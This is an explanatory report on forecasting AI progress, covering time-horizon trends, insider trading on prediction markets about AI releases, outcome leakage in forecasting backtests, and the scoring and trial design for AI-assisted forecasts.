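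Growing from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. But the 50% time horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, and METR says the two horizons follow very similar trends. At that pace, 1.5 hours would grow to about 8 by the end of the year. Todd predicted 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9. Forecasters could have made a prediction that high using only published information.

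An AI assistant can do this arithmetic in seconds, which could help people who would otherwise guess. Judging whether the fast trend will last is harder, and people who follow the evidence closely can still get it wrong. The Redwood Research post reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above its author's expectations. He adjusted his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

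Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI narrows differences in skill among forecasters. The GPT-4 Turbo assistants left those differences about the same, while the statistical models in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition may have widened them. Neither experiment tested whether AI helps people judge trends in AI.

### Better tools and paid data

The GPT-4 Turbo experiment suggests that access to a stronger model can itself be an advantage. If only some forecasters can use the best models, AI may widen the differences between them.

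The cost of good tools seems to be a small barrier for people who build AI forecasters. Metaculus surveyed 39 builders in autumn 2025. Prize winners used 1.75 research sources on average, compared with 1.00 for the others, and called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, or about $140 for 100 questions, compared with $0.50 per question in the lower half of the winners.

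The extra spending may not have caused the better results, since builders who spend more may also be more careful. Hobbyists regularly finish in the top five, and development time was almost unrelated to score. Metaculus compared search services over three seasons and found none consistently better than the rest. A cheap tool may therefore provide most of the benefit.

An AI assistant normally can't read data its user hasn't paid for. The Information, a news site about technology companies, sells subscribers databases on AI companies, chips and data centres. A subscriber who lets an assistant search such databases gains more than a non-subscriber with the same assistant. That would widen the gap between them, though no experiment seems to have measured by how much.

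### Results that nobody has published

LEAP's survey question about time horizons provides a good example of unpublished information. METR reportedly evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March. It published the result, an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and three days before it closed.

Todd says AI reached three hours in April, probably because he dates the result by the model's announcement. The publication date matters more for judging what forecasters could have known. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so even without the March date, someone at METR must have been working on the result while panelists were answering.

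Knowing the result would have helped a forecaster in April. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2.33 times the published record. Multiplying 3.1 hours by the same factor gives 7.2 hours, about double their forecast. Anyone who knew the result would also have known that a forecast below 3.1 hours was almost certainly too low, because a record can't fall unless METR corrects it.

There is no evidence that any panelist knew the result early. The medians couldn't reveal whether a few did, because a few well-informed people barely move the median of a large group. Some panelists may also have answered after 8 May, when anyone could look up the result. The Forecasting Research Institute could check whether later forecasts were higher, though people who answer late may differ in other ways.

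Before 8 May, an AI assistant could not have found the result on the web, but it could have helped someone estimate it from other published scores, as two outsiders did for the 50% horizon. On 7 April, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared general capability scores with METR's results for earlier models. The two were very closely related across 14 reasoning models (*R*² = 0.977), and the relationship implied a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos.

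*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and estimated that Mythos's higher capability score was equivalent to 2.86 doublings:

$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87\ \text{hours}$$

The estimates differ by a factor of more than five, even though both start from capability scores. A close fit to past models doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a model that scores higher than all of them. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its results can't show which estimate was closer. But both estimates implied an improvement over Opus 4.6, which was useful to LEAP's panelists even without an exact figure.

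Some results stay unavailable for longer. In May, METR's page listed Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and METR warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. An assistant that reports the best published result may therefore understate what existing models can do, however well it searches.

### Do company insiders forecast better?

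People inside AI companies see results before anyone else, so they should have a forecasting advantage, especially when predicting the next few months. But no study seems to have scored their forecasts against those of outsiders on the same questions. If Todd is right that company leaders overestimated progress only slightly, their errors were smaller than most people's.

However, leaders' public statements may not be their honest forecasts. A chief executive may predict rapid progress to attract investors and staff, or sound cautious for fear of regulation. Surveys could make insiders look less well informed than they are, because employees may leave confidential, unpublished results out of their answers.

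Selective memory can also make insiders look better than they are. Suppose a share *p* of their predictions come true, and people remember a share *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the wrong ones. The share of remembered predictions that were correct is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

In a hypothetical case where 30% of predictions come true and people remember 80% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones, 63% of the predictions they remember were correct. Selective memory can also make predictions seem less accurate than they were, because critics may remember broken promises best. A fair comparison would need a list of predictions made before the outcomes were known.

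LEAP could begin to address this, since roughly 27 of its experts worked at leading AI companies. But even if these experts had a clear advantage, it would be hard to explain, because they might know unpublished results, follow public AI news more closely, or understand it better.

Inside information can also be wrong or incomplete. In 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors say he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential data, mostly about which people Google would name as its most searched of 2025. He first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then on the singer D4vd when the internal data changed, according to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). Early test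 results for an AI model can also mislead the people who see them, because the final score may differ and the company may delay the release.

### Trading on unpublished AI news

In the best-documented case of this kind at an AI company, OpenAI fired an employee who it said had used its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't reveal the trades, so they may not have been about a model release.

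The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company that flagged 77 positions related to OpenAI in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades. Some depended on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. This looks suspicious, but it would be stronger evidence if Unusual Whales had also said how many new accounts bet on the wrong outcome.

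A smaller case concerns GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. In the week before, several accounts bet on a release by 13 December, and four of them together made more than $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The accounts may have belonged to insiders, people who had heard rumours, or lucky guessers.

The account in the Google case may have traded on AI news too. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. But the charges concern search rankings, so prosecutors haven't backed this claim.

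Some bets that look like inside knowledge may just be good guesses. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, suggested that several accounts knew when Google would release Gemini 3.0 Flash. One had bet $14,000 on the second half of December. Market prices implied a 9% chance of a release before 15 December and a 91% chance of one before 31 December, or 82% between those dates, so the account had bet on the outcome those prices favoured. It had unrealised gains of over 40%, so it presumably bet before the market became so confident, but a good guess could explain that too.

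A much larger analysis suggests that informed trading is common on Polymarket, but it doesn't show how much of that trading concerns AI. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for accounts that made unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets in one direction. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate that the traders who placed them made about $143 million in unusual profits.

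The high win rate is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used profitability as one of the signals to flag bets. They found that the rate was far higher than chance would produce, but a skilled trader with no inside information would also beat chance. They acknowledge that they can't see what traders knew and can't rule out coincidence.

None of these cases is known to have involved a bet on a benchmark score or on whether a problem would be solved. Release dates still matter for milestone forecasts, because a model that comes out in January usually can't raise a public benchmark record by the previous December.

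### How a price spreads private information

When an insider buys, the price usually rises, and everyone who sees the new price learns something. The Kyle model, a standard model of informed trading, describes this precisely. One trader knows the true value *v* of a contract whose starting price is *p*₀. Others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. With a single round of trading, the expected price and the insider's expected profit are

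$$\mathbb{E}[\text{price}\mid v]=p_0+\frac{v-p_0}{2}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}\mid v]=\frac{\sigma_u}{2\sigma_v}(v-p_0)^2$$

Here *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of the other traders' total order, and *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of the contract's value given only public information. On average, the price moves halfway to the true value. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a company releases a model this month costs 20 cents. If the insider knows the release is certain, the price rises to about 60 cents. The public gets a better forecast, and the insider pays about 60 cents for something worth $1. These figures are approximate because the model assumes normally distributed values, while the contract pays either $1 or nothing. With more rounds of trading, the price would move closer to $1.

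*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports that tests on prediction markets support the model. It also points out that the market's operator doesn't need to know which traders have which information. This is an advantage over averaging, which can lose evidence unless someone knows what information the forecasters share. A trader with strong evidence can bet more, whereas an average usually gives everyone the same weight.

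Another study found that a small informed group, not the crowd as a whole, drives Polymarket's accuracy. It covered 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, as one of its researchers explains in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* Those traders might have no secret information and simply understand public facts better.

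Market prices can remain far from the truth even when someone knows it. According to Mitts and Ofir, the market price implied only a 17% chance of the US-Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026 when a suspicious account made its first trade, 71 minutes before the news broke. In the Google case, most traders gave D4vd almost no chance when Spagnuolo bet on him, according to KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Insiders have good reason to hide their trades and to buy before the price rises.

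Other traders can spread the information by copying those who have it. KIOS reports that Discord users noticed Spagnuolo's large bets and told one another to check his account. An AI tool could watch for such trades automatically, and *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues for detecting informed trading before an event rather than after it. Faster detection would move prices sooner but leave less profit for the insider, who might then not trade at all.

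An assistant that looks up prediction market prices can also pass on private information to people who never visit those markets. AI forecasters already rely on market prices, and GPT-4.5 nearly copied them on ForecastBench. But the price alone doesn't show whether it rose because of a leak, a false rumour or someone trying to mislead other traders.

In the Kyle model, the market maker breaks even on average, so the insider profits from uninformed traders' losses and earns more when there is more uninformed trading. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that without such trading, informed traders earn less and have less reason to gather information. A small market on a benchmark score therefore gives insiders little incentive to trade, and a play-money market gives them almost none. This may be why OpenAI's olympiad result still surprised traders on Manifold.

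Prediction market platforms have courted insiders as a source of "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, while OpenAI and Google forbid employees to trade on confidential information. Legal risk may also discourage such trades. According to The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), a US court let the first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market proceed in October 2026. The defendant is a soldier accused of trading on military secrets, and the court left open whether such contracts fall under the commodities law at issue. If enforcement stops insiders from trading, other traders will lose less money to them, but prices will contain less unpublished information for AI tools to pass on.

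## How to test these forecasts against later outcomes

The surest way to test a forecast is to record it, wait for the outcome and score it. For AI milestones the wait can last years, so researchers often run backtests instead. They ask an AI forecaster about events whose outcomes they already know, and try to keep it from seeing anything published after a chosen date. A backtest gives results in hours, but leaked information about the outcomes can make a poor forecaster look excellent.

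### How outcomes leak into backtests

An AI model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. Testers usually guard against this by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its developer says the training data ends, but that date is not guaranteed to be accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a visit in October.

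The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit, because developers rarely change a model after releasing it under a given version name. But if the model is recent, few questions will have resolved since its release.

A search tool can also find the outcome being forecast, even when it excludes pages published after a certain date, because publishers often update old pages without changing the date. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search service about a company's shares, limiting it to pages published by 21 July 2024. The answer included the price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

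Later information can also leak in subtly through search rankings. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, results about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine reflects what people have cared about since the pandemic. A search for AI benchmarks limited to 2023 could similarly favour the ones that became important later. Filtering out pages that reveal outcomes helps only partly, and it can introduce bias. It may remove a page that now reports the outcome but once contained a wrong prediction, which would have misled a forecaster at the time.

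The choice of questions can give away the answer even to a forecaster with no later information. Suppose a backtest run in 2026 includes the question of whether AI will reach a certain score before 2030. If the tester already knows the outcome, it must be yes, because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2030. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid this flaw by using only questions for which they could already have confirmed any possible answer. For AI milestones, that means dropping every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if AI has already reached the milestone.

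Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One set included the question of whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions right.

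AI models may also have had access to people's forecasts. Manifold's users had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the mathematical olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. An AI that matches the crowd on such a question may only be repeating what the crowd predicted. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much an AI improves on the crowd's forecast, which testers can then give to the AI openly.

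### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

One shortcut is to tell a model to use only what it knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 Metaculus questions and telling them to use only information from before 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have been about equally accurate on both sets.

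The models were much more accurate on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models were trained on more text about political and geopolitical outcomes. Famous AI milestones also receive a lot of coverage, so models may be just as bad at ignoring them.

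Checking the models' written reasoning would not have caught the problem. When the models reasoned step by step, the remaining gap was 0.097 for the three models trained specifically to reason and 0.067 for the other six, yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date they were told to follow.

Some of the remaining gap could also come from how far ahead the model has to forecast. A model that obeyed perfectly would be forecasting from January 2023, so questions that resolved in 2025 would be harder for it than questions that resolved in 2023. People did about equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they made their forecasts in the first two weeks after each question opened, so they didn't have to look further ahead on the newer set.

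A comparison of two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024 is more convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from having the outcomes in its training data.

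### Disputed claims of parity

Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed in 2024 that language models were superhuman forecasters. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the crowd. But they had recalibrated only the system's forecasts. Without recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd. An informal retest on other questions did not reproduce the lead.

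The case for the AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, is stronger. It combines ten separate forecasts, runs further searches to settle disagreements between them, and recalibrates the result. Alur and colleagues compared it with the median superforecaster forecast on past ForecastBench questions.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | *p*-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
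| Original set (498) | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| Updated set (602) | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Market questions in the original set (76) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the system and the superforecasters may be equally accurate, but this is unproven. Before recalibration, the system scored 0.1125 on the original set, slightly worse than the superforecasters. When Alur and colleagues recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts too, the system kept its lead.

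The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, but a forecaster searches many times per question. If it ran 20 searches and leaks were independent, 28% of questions would have at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share lower. To test the effect of leaks, they changed the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five suspected leaks. The Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, but that increase of 0.0007 is about a fifth of the lead over superforecasters on the original set.

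On a separate set of market questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat every other model the researchers had tried. They called its performance "a mirage" after finding that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

The training cutoff is also a concern. The AIA Forecaster ran on OpenAI's o3, and the technical report gives o3's cutoff as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. The earliest outcomes date from late July 2024, only about two months after the later cutoff. Using o3's release date, April 2025, as the limit would exclude many of the questions.

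Alur and colleagues also tested the system on live markets, whose outcomes could not leak because they were not yet known. The system scored 0.1002 on 64 markets that closed by 26 August 2025, and the market prices scored 0.1111. The researchers say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the two scores. The test included no superforecasters, and every market closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, so it offers little evidence about whether the system matches superforecasters on longer-term questions.

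Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, reached the opposite conclusion, but did so by comparing a mean with a median. Lu tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from summer 2024. The best model, o3, had a reported Brier score of 0.1352, which is the mean of its squared errors across questions. The reported score for experts hired by Metaculus, 0.0225, is the median of theirs. Giving 85% to the right answer produces a squared error of 0.0225, so a median that low is unremarkable, and it doesn't reflect how badly the experts did on their worst questions.

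Two comparisons between experts and models show no clear winner. In the first, the experts' mean was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, but the difference is about one standard error, and the experts answered only 157 of the questions, which may have been harder than the rest. On a later set, the experts averaged 0.1222 over 41 questions and the best model averaged 0.1307 over 130.

Lu's study includes a useful check for leakage. For the later set, Lu collected news articles on the day each question opened, so they couldn't contain the outcome. For the main set, Lu collected articles afterwards using a date limit. o3 scored 0.1375 on the later set and 0.1352 on the main set. If the date limit had failed badly, o3's score on the main set should have been much better.

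### How resolution changes the score

A live test avoids leakage, but its results still depend on how the organisers resolve the questions. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast for OSWorld was 60%. Epoch AI revised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

On RE-Bench, the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, measured on five of the seven tasks. If the model had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, the full score would have been below 1.1, and the forecast would have been too high instead of too low. The highest possible average also depends on which two tasks are missing, because the tasks have different maximums. For five tasks, it ranges from 1.54 to 2.03.

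OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk categories matters even more. The median forecast gave a 40% chance that the company would raise its persuasion rating. Counting the deleted category as "not raised" would have improved the survey's Brier score on these ratings from about 0.26 to 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If OpenAI had kept the category and raised the rating, the score would have worsened to 0.28.

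Corrections to a benchmark create a similar problem. In June 2026, FrontierMath's maintainers published a version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If a forecasting question refers only to the best score "on FrontierMath", it is unclear which version counts, and a model could lose points on the old version for correct answers. LEAP's question avoids this ambiguity by specifying the original problems.

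A model can also have two valid scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. A forecast of 80% would be 17 points too high or 20 points too low, depending on which score is used. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models, but whoever writes a forecasting question has to specify in advance which score counts.

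### Rules to fix in advance

Organisers can prevent most of these disputes by settling a few matters before anyone forecasts:

- which version of the benchmark counts, and what happens if its maintainers change or correct it
- who must measure the score, and whether a company's own figure is enough
- what the AI may use, including tools, software, repeated attempts, time and money
- whether the deadline applies to the model's release, the test or the publication of the result
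- how the question resolves if nobody runs the full test or the category disappears
- when the outcome becomes final, so that later corrections no longer affect scores
- how to score the forecasts, and which simple rule to compare them with.

Scoring forecasts against the original version of a benchmark is fair to the people who made them, but that version may be faulty. Organisers could use the original for the official score and publish a second score based on the corrected version, so that readers can see if forecasters did well on one and badly on the other.

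Mistakes in resolution also affect the best forecast to give. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool. Suppose 3% of resolutions are wrong and a forecaster is 99% sure that a milestone will be reached. The chance that the question resolves yes is 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 96%, so a forecaster who honestly answers 99% would look overconfident.

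### Scoring numbers and dates

For numerical forecasts, LEAP's penalty for each percentile, known as quantile loss or pinball loss, works well. For the 2025 survey's median forecast on Cybench, which was 62% against an outcome of 82%, it is

$$L_{0.5}(62,82)=0.5\times(82-62)=10\ \text{points}$$

A forecaster who also gives a range can earn credit for reflecting their uncertainty accurately. Suppose someone gave 45% as the 10th percentile and 78% as the 90th, and the outcome was 82%. The penalty is 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 for the 10th percentile and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the 90th. If the 90th percentile had been 90%, its penalty would have been only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. An unnecessarily wide range also increases the penalty, so forecasters do best by giving the percentiles they believe.

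Scores on some benchmarks may be harder to predict than scores on others, so it helps to compare each forecast's loss with the loss from a simple rule, such as predicting no change. On Cybench, predicting no change from 35% would have given a loss of 23.5 points, and the median forecast's loss was 57% lower. The size of the reduction depends on which starting score the rule uses. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast's loss was 73% lower than the loss from repeating the outdated starting score, but only 23% lower than the loss from repeating o3's score.

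For a full probability distribution, Xu and colleagues recommend the continuous ranked probability score. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of *x* or less, and *y* is the actual outcome, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\right)^2dx$$

The term in bold is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the squared errors for every possible threshold, and a lower total is better.

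When the forecast is a date, each threshold is a deadline. Evaluators can therefore start scoring before AI reaches the milestone, by adding up the squared errors for the deadlines that have passed. In this invented example, AI reaches the milestone during 2028.

| Deadline (end of year) | Reached by then? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
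| 2026 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2027 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 2028 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |

At the end of 2027, before the milestone is reached, the cautious forecaster is ahead with an average score of 0.085, against 0.445 for the bold forecaster. A year later the averages are 0.087 and 0.298, so the bold forecaster has caught up a little but is still behind. The three deadlines concern a single event, so they count as one question in any estimate of how strong the evidence is.

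Organisers should fix the scoring dates in advance and include milestones that AI has not reached by then. Scoring only the milestones it has reached makes forecasts look biased towards late dates, as in the CUSP test. Organisers should also ask forecasters for probabilities at several deadlines. A median date alone gives only a 50% probability that AI will reach the milestone by that date, which earns the same score whether or not it does.

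### A trial of AI assistance

These scores can show whether AI helped a forecaster only if the organisers also control who gets the help. A direct trial on AI milestones could compare four forecasting methods against a simple trend rule.

| Forecast | Help available |
|---|---|
| Unaided person | Question, resolution rules and current score |
| Person with search | The same, plus a search engine without AI answers |
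| Person with AI | The same, plus search and an AI assistant |
| AI alone | The same information and search, but no person |
| Trend rule | A formula fixed before the trial |

Comparing people who have AI with people who have only search would show what the assistant adds beyond access to current facts. Comparing the AI-assisted forecasts with those the AI makes alone would show whether the person contributes anything, and including the trend rule would show whether any of these forecasts are more accurate than a simple formula.

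The organisers should randomise by both question and person. Each participant would get AI help on a random selection of questions, so that every question has both assisted and unassisted forecasts. But someone who learns about a new model from the assistant will remember it on the next question. To limit this, the organisers could assign questions about the same benchmark or company as a group. They could also randomly choose some participants who never get AI help. If those participants did worse on unassisted questions than people who had used the assistant earlier, that would be evidence that people retain what they learn from it.

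Everyone should record a forecast before anyone gets AI help, then revise it. People without AI should have the same amount of time to revise. Writing down a first forecast might make people reluctant to change it, so a few people chosen at random should skip that step. The organisers should log searches, the AI's answers and any number it suggested. They could use these records to check whether people corrected an outdated score, copied the AI's forecast or changed their reasoning.

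Payment should depend on each person's own score rather than their rank. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning, rather than the chance that each answer was correct. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and ten milestones will all be reached if progress is fast and none if it is slow. Someone who honestly answers 50% to each will get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who answers 100% to each will score 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, but will beat the honest forecaster half the time. If another contestant answers 0% to each, one of the two will always beat the honest forecaster.

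A good candidate for the trend rule comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale using the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. The capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 30% and *α* is 3. A year's progress adds 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 to the log-odds, which gives a forecast of 69%.

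Ho and colleagues think the rule probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well, so its forecasts for those may be too low. A single capability figure also misses specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. To turn the rule's forecasts into probabilities, the organisers would have to estimate its typical error from past results before the trial starts.

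### How many questions the trial needs

Suppose the organisers want to detect an improvement of 0.03 in the Brier score, for example from 0.20 to 0.17. For each question, they would subtract the average score of people with AI from that of people without it. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of independent questions needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.15^2}{0.03^2}=196$$

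The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real gain of this size four times in five. The standard deviation is an assumption, and a pilot could provide a better figure. If the standard deviation were 0.30, the trial would need 784 questions.

AI milestones are not independent, however. If questions come in clusters of ten, such as ten about the same model release, and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises to

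$$196\times[1+(10-1)\times0.3]\approx725$$

That is about 73 clusters. Recruiting more people makes each question's average more precise, but can't replace the missing questions.

Participants won't always follow the rules either. If 20% of people in the group without AI use a chatbot anyway, and 10% of those with an assistant ignore it, the two groups differ in AI use by only 70 percentage points. If everyone who uses AI benefits equally, a true gain of 0.03 would look like 0.021, and the trial would need about twice as many questions to detect it. Excluding the people who broke the rules would reduce the number of questions needed but undo the randomisation, since those people may differ from everyone else.

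A more serious problem is that results for all of a year's milestones may depend on how fast AI improves that year. If the assistant makes everyone expect faster progress, it will seem helpful in a fast year and harmful in a slow one. Suppose this gives the differences on any two questions, even in separate clusters, a correlation of just 0.05. With unlimited questions from one year, the standard error would still be 0.15 × √0.05, or about 0.034, which is larger than the gain the trial is designed to detect. Reaching 80% power would take about ten separate periods.

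Nobody knows what that correlation would be, but even a small one could ruin a large trial held in a single year. Several smaller trials in different years would probably reveal more.

### Short-range questions and distant milestones

Questions that resolve within six months can give timely feedback on whether an assistant finds current scores, avoids arithmetic mistakes and gives well-calibrated near-term probabilities. They are much less informative about forecasts of milestones several years away, because small differences in the assumed rate of progress add up over time.

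Ho and colleagues, for example, found that capability on their scale is closely related to the length of task an AI can complete. The upper end of their confidence interval for the rate of progress implies tasks 2.3 times as long as the lower end does after one year, and more than 11 times as long after three years. Their forecast for October 2028 was tasks of 17 weeks, with a correspondingly wide interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

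A six-month test would barely distinguish between those rates. On a benchmark where the best score is now 50% and *α* is 3, the slow rate predicts 66% and the fast rate 73%. That seven-point gap is about the size of the OSWorld revision. If measurement problems and chance give scores a standard deviation of six points around the trend, a result of exactly 73% would only roughly double the odds for the fast rate.

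Short-range questions also can't show whether a trend will continue. Until a trend breaks, people who extend it will score better than people who expect a slowdown. The best available test is to have the same people forecast the same milestones at six months, one year, two years and three years, and to score each forecast when it falls due. The organisers could then check whether people who forecast well at six months also do so at three years.

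By the time the three-year results arrive, people will be using different AI models. The organisers can't rerun the trial with a newer assistant on the same questions, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. They would have to add new questions every year and test new assistants on them.
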